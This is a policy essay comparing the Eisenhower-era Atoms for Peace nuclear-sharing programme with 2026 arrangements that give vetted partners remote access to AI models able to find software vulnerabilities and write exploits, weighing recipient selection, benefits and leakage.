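# Atoms for Peace and the Sharing of Cyber-Capable AI with Chosen Partners

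## What was shared under Atoms for Peace, and what is being shared now

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the countries with nuclear technology share it with the rest of the world for peaceful purposes. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States gave foreign governments reactors, nuclear fuel, training and technical information in return for a promise of peaceful use. In 2026 AI companies and the US government began something similar with artificial intelligence. They give chosen organisations access to AI models that can find software flaws and write working attacks on them, so that the organisations can repair the flaws before criminals or hostile states use them.

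Nuclear technology and these AI models are both dual-use. Much of the help a recipient wants for its power stations or software is also help it would need for a weapon or an attack, and even an honest recipient may have the technology stolen. But a supplier who shares nothing gives up the benefits, and may only delay others in developing the technology themselves. The more the peaceful and harmful uses overlap, the harder it is to decide what to share.

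### Why civil and military nuclear work overlap

Reactors and atomic bombs both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. An atom that splits releases neutrons, small particles that can split other atoms and release more neutrons. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady and uses the heat, while in a bomb the reaction grows uncontrollably in a tiny fraction of a second. Only a few materials, called fissile, can sustain the reaction, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium.

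Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between three and five per cent, while weapons typically use about ninety. Fuel for an ordinary power station therefore cannot be used as a bomb, but the operators of the plant that made it could keep enriching uranium to weapons grade. By the time uranium reaches reactor grade, they have already done more than half of the work needed.

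Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, where some of the ordinary uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and changes into it. It stays in the fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Civil operators have a reason to reprocess because plutonium can go back into a reactor as fuel, but a government can also use the separated plutonium to make a bomb.

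Reactors differ a good deal in how much they help a weapons programme. Research reactors are small, generate no electricity, and are used for experiments, training and making isotopes (radioactive materials used in medicine and industry). Most make little plutonium, although the larger ones can make enough for a weapon over time. Many early ones ran on highly enriched uranium, which can itself be used in a bomb. Power reactors generate electricity and make far more plutonium. Either kind also gives a country engineers who know how to handle radioactive material.

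For this reason, scholars distinguish civil nuclear assistance from sensitive nuclear assistance. Civil assistance covers reactors, fuel, materials, training and know-how for peaceful purposes. Sensitive assistance is help with the steps closest to a bomb, chiefly enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the limiting factor for a weapon, and that the plants that make them need special scrutiny.

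In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, asked a board of consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) described the peaceful and the military development of atomic energy as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a promise not to build bombs would rest on good faith alone. The consultants thought inspection was vital but not sufficient while national governments ran the dangerous plants. Guarding a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take about 300 inspectors, and inspectors cannot look for a technique they have never heard of. The consultants worried more that a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to cheat too.

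### From secrecy to sharing

The consultants wanted to take the dangerous work away from national governments and give it to an international authority with a near-monopoly on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and controls afterwards. Neither side gave way, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, recounts that Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

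Congress had meanwhile chosen secrecy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country and forbade private exports. It set a maximum penalty of death for passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States. It also barred any exchange of information with other nations about the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place. The word "safeguards" later came to mean the accounting and inspections intended to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

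Secrecy did not preserve the American nuclear monopoly for long. In 1949, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953 and could not have one before 1950. The first Soviet test came within months of their report, as Robichaud notes in Asterisk. Britain tested its first weapon in 1952.

In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December that "the knowledge now possessed by several nations will eventually be shared by others", possibly by all. He proposed that governments with stockpiles of uranium and fissile material contribute some to a kind of bank under a new International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He said one advantage was that work could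 start without prior agreement on a complete system of worldwide inspection, which had been the sticking point in 1946.

The United States had a strategic motive as well as a generous one. It had far more fissile material than the Soviet Union, so it could easily spare its share of joint contributions to a bank, and these might keep Moscow from ever stockpiling enough bombs to destroy America's hundred largest cities. Eisenhower called the idea "Baruch by the backdoor", according to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), lecture notes critical of the programme. On that account, the administration worried much more about a Soviet knockout blow than about new countries getting the bomb. This would explain a gap in the plan that Soviet officials spotted at once. In private talks in March 1954, they asked how the United States could hope to limit the spread of weapons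 by handing out reactors that would make more plutonium. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, had devised a way to dilute the material in the bank so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it, but he and Eisenhower had not considered the plutonium that the recipients' own reactors would produce.

American law changed in August 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act, in which U.S. Congress (1954) declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military applications, and set up a programme to bring the peaceful benefits to "cooperating nations" as widely as technology and national security would allow. The programme worked through agreements for cooperation, which are bilateral, treaty-like agreements under which the United States supplies civil nuclear technology. They are also called 123 agreements, after the section of the Act that governs them. Congress kept a general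 ban, with specified exceptions, on exchanging "Restricted Data" with other nations. This category covered weapon design, the production of fissile material, and any information on nuclear power that the Commission had not yet declassified.

Most American help went through these bilateral agreements, and the international fuel bank never grew into what Eisenhower had described. Countries also shared a good deal of knowledge openly. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the American delegation exhibited a small research reactor. The French, trying to outdo both superpowers, told everyone in the hall how to extract plutonium from used fuel, which was sensitive knowledge by any later definition.

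Eighty-one nations unanimously approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), and the agency came into being when the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The IAEA describes its mission as both promoting and controlling the atom. Article II of the Statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

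That qualification was realistic. During the negotiations the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving power reactors through the agency hand over their used fuel, including the plutonium, for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, the talks stalled, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 then showed that inspectors would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened, and that as much as ten per cent of fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection, NuclearPolicy101 reports. So the United States knew from the start that the safeguards were weak, and went ahead with the program.

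The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. Countries that had already tested them agreed not to pass on weapons technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All parties were to cooperate on peaceful uses. France and China at first stayed out, as did India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. The treaty also lets a member run its own enrichment and reprocessing plants if it declares them and keeps their output peaceful, so a member can come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules.

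### What cyber-capable AI does

The AI programmes concern software flaws. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Security specialists call these flaws vulnerabilities. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a repair that removes it. A patch protects only those who install it, and it can also reveal the flaw, since a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program.

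Cyber-capable AI means a model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected partners access to the model, reports that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers have since patched both.

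The same skill serves attack and defence because both begin with finding a mistake in the code and understanding what it lets an attacker do. The attacker then writes an exploit, and the defender writes a patch. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which repairs are urgent.

Anthropic was nevertheless most worried about the step from flaw to exploit. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. They name this ability as a main reason for the restricted release. The model also lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

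Nuclear suppliers could at least draw lines at enrichment levels and reprocessing plants. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author observe that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent is exploit writing, which a developer can try to block while still allowing users to search for flaws. But blocking it also hinders honest defenders, so it separates legitimate from harmful use less clearly than the gap between five and ninety per cent enrichment does.

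### Remote use and possession

AI suppliers have one advantage that nuclear suppliers lacked, because they can let partners use a model without giving them a copy. Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer. Participants in Project Glasswing do not receive the weights of Mythos Preview. They send it requests and get answers over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

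Trusted access, which gives vetted users AI capabilities that the public does not get, usually relies on this arrangement. The developer can record each partner's requests, block some of them and end access at any time. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with looser blocking for those who qualify. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States could stop shipping fuel to a country that broke its promises, but it could not retrieve a reactor or undo the training of engineers.

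A good deal can still leak through remote access. A partner keeps everything the model has produced, including exploits for unrepaired flaws, and a thief who steals a partner's login can use the model as the partner does. Someone who collects enough of the model's answers can also train another model on them, a method called distillation, and reproduce part of the original's ability without access to its weights. If the weights leak, the supplier permanently loses control of the model, because the weights are easy to copy and no one can recall the copies.

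The AI programmes aim for differential access, which means shaping who may use these capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The nuclear record may help to answer whether sharing with chosen partners can do that. The relevant questions are how the United States chose its recipients, whether the promised benefits arrived, and how much weapons-relevant knowledge leaked in the process. Laws, signed agreements and declassified files show how officials chose. Records of the reactors that countries built, and what they did with them, provide evidence about the benefits.

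Leakage is the hardest to judge. Histories of single countries can trace a reactor or a group of trained scientists to a weapons programme, but they rarely settle whether the programme would have succeeded anyway. Statistical studies compare many countries with and without help, but the comparison is distorted by a selection effect, because the countries that received help already differed from those that did not. A government that privately wants a bomb, for example, has good reason to ask for a reactor. Supply rules were also tightened after India's 1974 nuclear test, so researchers can check what happened when some kinds of help became harder to get. The evidence on AI covers months, while the nuclear evidence covers decades, and much of the AI evidence comes from the companies that run the sharing programmes.

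## How the United States chose nuclear recipients: laws, agreements and archives

President Eisenhower opposed a fixed test for deciding which countries should get nuclear help. When the National Security Council (1955), his main forum for security policy, settled the programme's terms on 10 March 1955, the Treasury and the budget office proposed that the United States sell or lease nuclear materials and equipment, and give them away only in "exceptionally compelling circumstances". The budget director feared that without this rule foreign governments would line up for handouts. Eisenhower complained that officials were drawing up generalisations about a field they had not yet entered. He wanted to decide "case-by-case", and the adopted policy allowed gifts wherever they would serve American interests better than a sale or lease.

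Planners suggested inviting foreign scientists to help with an experimental power reactor in the United States. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council (1955) on 10 February that inviting only a few countries would offend the rest, while inviting many would endanger American secrets. Eisenhower thought the proposal was one more "gimmick".

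The United States offered modest nuclear help to many friendly governments and reserved closer cooperation for a few. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) lists research-reactor agreements with 33 countries and power-reactor agreements with eight. Only three countries had agreements in force that gave them access to classified information. This access was becoming less valuable because the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed in December 1956 to declassify everything essential to designing, building and running civilian power reactors.

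### From request to reactor

American officials often made the first approach. In early 1955 they asked every American embassy to report whether help with a research reactor was feasible in its host country, according to the Operations Coordinating Board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955). The board oversaw how departments carried out security policy. Twenty-four embassies also had to invite their host countries to nominate two people each for the first course at a new reactor school near Chicago. Officials planned to handle training requests roughly in order of arrival, while keeping some balance between regions. Applicants for the short courses on radioisotopes needed the equivalent of a bachelor's degree and a grasp of English. The plan includes no check on how a government might use the people trained.

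Under Section 123 of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, a country that wanted a reactor with American fuel needed an agreement for cooperation. It had to guarantee that it would not use the material for atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. The President had to find in writing that the agreement posed no unreasonable risk to American security, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then had thirty days to examine it. In 1965 the committee considered proposed agreements with Israel, Turkey, South Korea, Austria and Brazil in one hearing. The conditions have grown since then, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* lists nine non-proliferation criteria in today's law.

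The United States backed up these promises by capping most exported uranium at 20 per cent uranium-235, which it regarded as below weapons quality. It made exceptions for gram quantities and for reactors that test materials. The cap was later loosened, and Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries, could get highly enriched fuel for research under an agreement that took effect in July 1960.

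Countries with research reactors leased their fuel instead of buying it. Washington's policy was to require that used fuel be reprocessed in American plants, or under an international arrangement it found acceptable, so that recipients would not separate plutonium themselves. It also offered to buy the plutonium formed in American fuel for $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

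Inspections started later than the agreements they were meant to enforce. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission reported in April 1957 that the United States had negotiated 43 agreements but had not yet inspected anything under them and still had to work out how to carry out inspections. The next full account is *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a progress report to October 1960 that James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, passed to its members. By then American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries, and inspectors were visiting on schedule without incident. That month officials briefed Eisenhower on the legal means of recovering fuel from a country that broke its agreement.

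Recipients paid for construction up front. A research reactor cost anywhere from $100,000 to several million dollars to build, and tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to run. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered to pay half the construction cost, up to $350,000, but the United States paid only once the reactor was complete. For example, in May 1958 it committed a grant to Israel for a small research reactor at Nahal Sorek. An American company built the reactor, which first ran in June 1960. JTA's *U.S. Government Presents Israel with $350,000 for Atomic Energy Reactor* describes the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission handing the cheque to the Israeli ambassador after officials had certified the reactor as complete.

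Many more countries signed agreements than built reactors. In October 1960 the United States had 41 agreements in force with 39 countries, not counting those with Euratom and the IAEA. It had promised 22 reactor grants and paid only six. It had shipped about 825 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly four per cent of the 20,000 kilograms that Eisenhower had set aside for other countries in 1956. The grant programme had closed to new applicants in June 1960. After that, a government that wanted help with a research reactor had to weigh it against the other American aid it was asking for.

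### What officials hoped to gain

The 1955 policy had six objectives, five of which gave officials a reason to share nuclear technology. The United States wanted to keep its lead in peaceful nuclear technology, speed up nuclear development in friendly countries, bind those countries more closely together, stop the Soviet Union from exploiting the peaceful atom, and keep its access to foreign uranium and other raw materials. The sixth objective, preventing recipients from diverting nuclear material to weapons, gave officials a reason to be careful.

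Rivalry with the Soviet Union and concern for American prestige recur throughout the minutes. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, told the council in February 1955 that Eisenhower's 1953 speech had committed the United States, which would be in serious trouble if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". He dreaded the Soviets getting ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to use the programme to attract young leaders from around the world before Moscow did.

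The Operations Coordinating Board treated sharing partly as a way to soften news about American bombs. It drew up a calendar for 1955 with weapons tests in one column and peaceful projects in another, so that officials could release good news just before and after a test. When the United States set aside 100 kilograms of nuclear material for the future IAEA in late 1954, the board noted that information officers were using the gesture to rebut Soviet charges that it had watered down Eisenhower's proposal. Eisenhower suggested a nuclear-powered merchant ship that could sail the world as a "travelling showcase", and hoped to have something of the kind before Asian and African leaders met in Indonesia in April 1955.

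The Soviet challenge was smaller than these worries imply. By 1957 Moscow had offered little beyond isotopes and training to countries outside its own bloc and China, except Yugoslavia and Egypt, and American officials did not consider this a significant challenge. By 1960 it had supplied research reactors to those two countries, offered one to Indonesia and exchanged missions with Iraq. The possibility of a Soviet offer still affected American terms, because a country that disliked inspections could hope for a supplier that did not ask for them.

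The United States responded by seeking common rules among suppliers. Britain put similar safeguards into its draft agreements with West Germany and Japan, and Canada told governments seeking its uranium that they should expect the same. The Soviet Union answered evasively when American officials asked whether it would adopt such safeguards. In 1960 Lay reported that the United States would have to reassess its safeguards policy if other suppliers did not adopt comparable safeguards.

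Alliance politics also affected what kind of agreement a country got. From about 1959 the United States encouraged many partners to seek help through the IAEA, and let its agreements with Chile, Colombia, Lebanon and Pakistan expire for that purpose. It planned to keep direct agreements where it had large joint programmes or where "political considerations" made them preferable. Officials also hoped that joint nuclear projects would draw uncommitted Asian countries closer to the United States and help to unite Europe.

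By early 1957 about a dozen American firms were offering research reactors for export, and six had sold a total of 16 abroad. Four went to West Germany and two each to Denmark, Japan and the Netherlands, so most of the early orders came from countries that already had strong industries. The government's policy was to supply goods and services only where private firms could not.

Morehead Patterson, who negotiated for the United States on atomic energy, was also president of American Machine & Foundry, according to Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge*. The company's atomic subsidiary had sold four of the 16 reactors by 1957. This does not prove that he steered any orders, but a government that wanted to keep commerce out of its choice of partners would have picked another negotiator.

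Access to uranium mattered early on but later became less important. Belgium, which controlled the Congo's mines, and Canada were among the first countries to get power-reactor agreements, although both were also allies with engineers who could use the help. In 1957 officials expected to have enough uranium until 1966 but wanted to protect supplies after that. By 1960 the world market had a surplus.

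It is hard to rank these motives from the documents alone. Officials wrote the progress reports for the National Security Council, which dealt with strategy, so they had good reason to stress strategic gains. The files of exporters or of the Commerce Department might make sales look more important. The council's minutes are better evidence because they record disagreements. In the February meeting, the objections to an ambitious programme concerned secrecy and cost, and most of the arguments were settled on foreign policy grounds.

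The United States gave less weight than one might expect to a recipient's ability to use the technology. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, warned that it would be "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technical base. Eisenhower replied that such countries could train their staff while the plant was being built.

### Turkey, Yugoslavia and India

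Turkey got an agreement quickly because it was an ally, but the alliance did little to speed up its reactor. At the February 1955 meeting, Cutler wanted to revise the policy before officials acted on any of it. Eisenhower said he wished to go ahead as fast as possible with the Turks, who were strong allies and badly needed more power. That June, Turkey signed the first agreement of the programme. The United States did not commit a grant for the reactor until some time between July 1959 and October 1960.

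A country did not have to be an American ally to receive a reactor if both superpowers wanted its friendship. Yugoslavia had a communist government outside the Soviet bloc and no agreement for cooperation with the United States. But a new agreement between Washington and the IAEA, in force from August 1959, let the United States supply reactors and fuel to IAEA members that had no bilateral agreement. Yugoslavia obtained an American research reactor this way, with a grant of $200,000 towards its cost and another $150,000 for equipment. The Soviet Union was also helping Yugoslavia with a research reactor.

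India's case was the slowest of the three. By early 1955 the United States had sold India heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, without enriched fuel from abroad. Two years later the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission judged that India was determined to avoid safeguards and seemed to be planning its own sources of nuclear material, free of outside control. India was not among the 33 countries with research-reactor agreements, although officials were discussing a power agreement with it.

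At the IAEA, India then led the opposition to international inspections. In September 1960 the agency's members rejected a resolution, initiated by India, that American officials thought would have gutted the proposed inspection system. In October India invited international bids for a power plant near Bombay. American officials had heard that Moscow would offer India a large reactor on easy credit, without safeguards. Washington kept negotiating even though India was openly resisting the main protection against misuse, and the two governments signed an agreement in 1963. India's own objections to the terms had caused the delay.

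### How much a possible bomb counted

The progress reports of 1957 and 1960 list no country that Washington refused because it might want nuclear weapons. In 1957 officials were discussing power-reactor agreements with 16 more countries. Among them were India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, all of which later stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for many years. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, already had a power-reactor agreement. Officials noticed that France, West Germany, Japan and India wanted nuclear materials of their own, but discussed this as a loss of American influence and did not connect it to weapons.

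These omissions have more than one possible explanation. Officials may have raised doubts about particular governments in intelligence files or in conversation, or quietly let a request drop. Suspicion would also have been hard to act on in 1957, when few governments had made any decision about a bomb and the agreements covered small reactors. Still, the programme's managers were reporting on each of their objectives, including preventing diversion, and that was the natural place to mention any screening of countries for an interest in weapons.

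Officials understood the technical danger. According to NuclearPolicy101, the State Department's planning staff, under Robert Bowie, had proposed that the IAEA run shared fuel plants so that developing countries would not separate plutonium or enrich uranium themselves. Shared plants would have made it less important to guess each government's intentions. But the IAEA did not exist yet, and only four countries knew how to separate plutonium or enrich uranium. Eisenhower also doubted that nuclear power would be economical for another decade or more, so the problem could seem distant.

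By April 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which managed the policy, had noticed that its objective on diversion covered only the nuclear material that the United States supplied. They warned that the material produced in recipients' reactors was at least as important a problem. Soviet officials had raised the same point three years earlier, and dozens of agreements were already in place by the time the warning reached the council.

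The laws, agreements and archives are good evidence of what officials thought and which terms they set. They are not enough to judge whether the officials chose well, which depends on what recipients did with the help and what they would have done without it. A refusal might have kept a country from learning reactor engineering for years, or might have led it to get a Soviet reactor without inspections.

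### Why suppliers help: evidence from many countries

Declassified American papers cover only one supplier, whose officials had reasons to present their choices in a good light. Political scientists have therefore looked for patterns in which countries help which others. *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann 2012) draws on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. It compares pairs of countries that signed such agreements with pairs that did not, to find which features of a relationship made an agreement more likely.

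Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and countries that share an enemy with them, and that democracies favour other democracies. He argues that this is because suppliers use civil nuclear assistance to gain influence. The assistance strengthens the recipient's economy and prestige, and shows that the supplier takes the relationship seriously. The supplier can also hope for something in return, such as diplomatic support or a steady supply of oil.

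The American papers fit this pattern well. Turkey was an ally on the Soviet border, and Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow. The number of agreements is a loose measure of help, though, since it reflects whom a supplier was courting more than how much technology the supplier transferred.

Fuhrmann's finding about shared enemies also makes the effects of assistance harder to study. A country that shares an enemy with the supplier often has a security reason to want its own bomb. If suppliers prefer such countries, the selection effect comes from the suppliers' preferences as well as from the ambitions of governments that ask for reactors.

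Sensitive assistance seems to follow a different logic. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology and of weapons know-how in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He observes that a nuclear-armed country is much harder to threaten or invade, so a state that can send forces into a region loses freedom of action when a country there gets the bomb. A state that could never have intervened there loses little.

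Kroenig predicts that a supplier is less likely to give sensitive nuclear help to a country over which it can project military power, and more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy. He also predicts that a supplier is more likely to help if it does not depend on a superpower that could punish it for doing so. He found support for all three predictions in data on transfers since 1951, but little support for economic explanations, such as a need for export earnings.

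France's help to Israel, beginning in the late 1950s, is the clearest example. France had little ability to use force against Israel, and the two shared an enemy in Egypt. France supplied a large reactor and a plant for separating plutonium. The Soviet Union's help to China fits the pattern less well. They shared an enemy in the United States, but the Soviet Union could threaten China with force, so it had much to lose if China gained nuclear weapons. Moscow cut off the help around 1960, after a few years.

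On Kroenig's account, the United States, with forces all over the world, should have been the most reluctant supplier of sensitive technology. American policy mostly fits this. Washington spread research reactors widely but tried to keep reprocessing in its own plants. It made some exceptions for close allies, however. By 1960 it was advising Eurochemic, a European company owned by a group of countries, which was building a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium.

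## What benefits the sharing brought to recipients and to the supplier

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter", know famine only as history and live far longer than their parents. Peter Lavoy's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, published by the Arms Control Association, quotes the speech as an example of the hopes of the time. Time's *Lost Momentum* describes small nations happily making shopping lists and imagining cheap power from their own reactors.

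Officials were more careful in private. In 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission reported that developing countries had at first expected atomic energy to bring a richer and healthier life immediately. Conferences and visiting experts had since shown them how long this would take and how much groundwork it needed. By then the United States was concentrating its work in poorer countries on training, research laboratories and the use of isotopes in medicine and farming.

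### Research reactors

Twenty-six countries had received reactor grants by the time the grants ended in 1962, according to GAO's *Foreign Nuclear Energy Programs* (1975), a report by Congress's auditors. All but Yugoslavia got the full $350,000, for a total of about $9 million. Another $2.7 million paid for laboratory equipment in 19 countries. The reactors' heat output ranged from 10 kilowatts in Colombia to 30 megawatts in Sweden.

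According to the IAEA's *Research Reactors* (2004), developing countries had no research reactors in 1955, 18 in 1960 and 41 in 1965. The number has stayed between 80 and 90 since the mid-1980s. These totals include reactors from the Soviet Union and other suppliers as well as American ones.

Scientists use research reactors mainly as a source of neutrons. They can put a sample of soil or ore in the reactor and identify its elements from the radiation it gives off. In the IAEA's 2004 survey, 71 reactors were used for this kind of analysis, 68 for teaching, 63 for training and 48 for making isotopes, with many used for several of these purposes.

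Many of the reactors had too little work. In 2004 the IAEA counted 274 in operation and judged that the world no longer needed so many. A minority prospered because they had unusually strong neutron beams or had found paying customers. A much larger number were under-used, some because their original task was finished and others because newer technology could do the work more cheaply. Ridikas (2010), presenting the agency's data, classed half of the world's research reactors as under-used. The least busy group ran for the equivalent of fewer than four weeks a year at full power. By 2019 the number in operation had fallen to 224, and the IAEA still described several as under-used.

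These figures cover the whole world, and the United States and Russia had about 40 per cent of the operating reactors in 2004, so they do not show how many of the 26 grant reactors stood idle. Running hours are also a poor measure for a small teaching reactor, which may need to run only a few hours a week.

Some recipients built a research community around their reactor. Mustafa, in a favourable account from Pakistan, describes the American-supplied reactor there as the hub of the country's physics, chemistry and engineering laboratories. Thailand still has an Office of Atoms for Peace, with about 400 staff. But Hymans (2023), a political scientist, argues that nuclear cooperation also made it easier for scientists from developing countries to move to richer ones. He uses this to explain why the help may have slowed weapons programmes, but their departure would also have reduced the peaceful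 benefits.

### Isotopes in medicine and farming

Isotopes probably did the most for ordinary people. In a common type of scan, doctors inject a small amount of technetium-99m and use a camera to follow its radiation through the body. Ridikas reports that this isotope is used in over 80 per cent of diagnostic nuclear imaging, or more than 30 million examinations a year. Research reactors produce over 95 per cent of the molybdenum-99 from which hospitals obtain it.

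One of the main producers of medical isotopes is the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, which received one of the 26 American grants. Patients do not need a reactor in their own country, because a few large reactors supply hospitals worldwide. When Petten and a Canadian reactor were out of action in 2010, hospitals in many countries ran short of isotopes. Most of the small reactors in poorer countries could not have filled the gap. Patients in those countries benefited from nuclear medicine, but much of that benefit came from imported isotopes.

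Farm scientists use isotopes to trace how plants take up fertiliser, and irradiate plants to cause mutations from which breeders select better crops. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission was arranging to supply a cobalt source to an agricultural institute at Turrialba, Costa Rica, so that researchers could irradiate plants in the field. This work does not require a local reactor. American aid for it was often small. GAO's list of technical grants includes $1,000 for Costa Rica and $3,000 for isotope work in Iceland.

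Nobody kept good records of the results of Atoms for Peace, so any total for lives saved or harvests improved would be a guess. Ten years after the IAEA's founding, its *Fulfilling the Atomic Promise* still cited demonstrations of what nuclear techniques could do for food, water and health. In 1997, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety* raised concerns about the agency's technical aid, and the agency was only beginning to measure how well its projects performed.

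### Electricity

Nuclear power disappointed even in rich countries at first. In 1957 Euratom planned to have 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, and American officials publicly called this feasible. Then Western Europe had too much coal, and prospectors discovered new oil and Saharan gas. The United States offered European utilities loans, fuel guarantees and an assured buyer for their plutonium if they built reactor types developed in America. This joint programme aimed for about 1,000 megawatts. Lay reported in 1960 that its first round had produced only one qualifying project, a 150-megawatt plant in southern Italy that was already under way. By then officials no longer expected American help to make nuclear power competitive in high-cost countries within five years.

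Developing countries had a more basic problem. A large power station needs many customers close together, but according to an early IAEA article, demand outside the big cities was scattered in tiny pockets. Lack of power held back industry, and without industry there was too little demand to justify a big plant. Reactors did not solve this problem, because they were expensive to build and produced cheap electricity only if they were large and ran most of the time.

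Of the 26 countries that received a research-reactor grant, 14 had generated electricity at a nuclear power station by the end of 2024. Seven were Japan and six Western European countries: Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and West Germany. The other seven were Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Some of the twelve countries that had not, such as Norway and Denmark, were rich and managed well without nuclear power. Austria finished a nuclear power station, but its voters decided in 1978 not to switch it on.

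Countries that did build plants often built far fewer than they had planned. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of large corporations, reports that in the early 1970s Brazil was predicting up to 50,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, and Argentina 30,000. In 2000 Brazil had about 1,900 megawatts and Argentina just under 1,000. South Korea is the main exception. It started with a 100-kilowatt American research reactor and opened its first power station in 1978. It now gets around 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and exports reactors.

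India received no reactor grant, but it got the most help with electricity. The US Agency for International Development lent it about $72 million for a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, which began generating in 1969. It was the only nuclear plant the agency had financed by 1974.

### What recipients had to provide themselves

A recipient got the reactor, fuel, technical reports and some training more or less as a package, whether or not it had a plan for using them.

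Almost everything else depended on the recipient. It had to pay all the running costs and whatever construction costs the grants didn't cover. GAO noted that foreign governments and utilities had to invest substantial funds. A government also had to pay scientists well enough to keep them, and isotopes were useful only if hospitals had the doctors and equipment to use them. To generate nuclear electricity, a country needed a large grid and a power company that could borrow money and manage a project lasting many years.

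According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American national laboratories set up "sister" programmes with institutes in Turkey, Thailand, South Korea and Colombia. The four countries got similar help, but the results were very different. South Korea built a large nuclear industry, while Thailand and Colombia never built a nuclear power station. Turkey began building one only in 2018, with Russian help. Four countries are too few to prove much, and Colombia has plentiful hydropower, but the comparison suggests that the recipient's money, institutions and need for electricity mattered more than the American help. The AI programmes also depend on what the recipient already has, because a partner that learns of a software flaw still needs programmers to repair it.

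War and politics could also cancel the benefit. The United States helped South Vietnam build a small reactor at Dalat, then removed the fuel in 1975, shortly before the country fell. The reactor worked again only after Soviet engineers rebuilt it in the 1980s.

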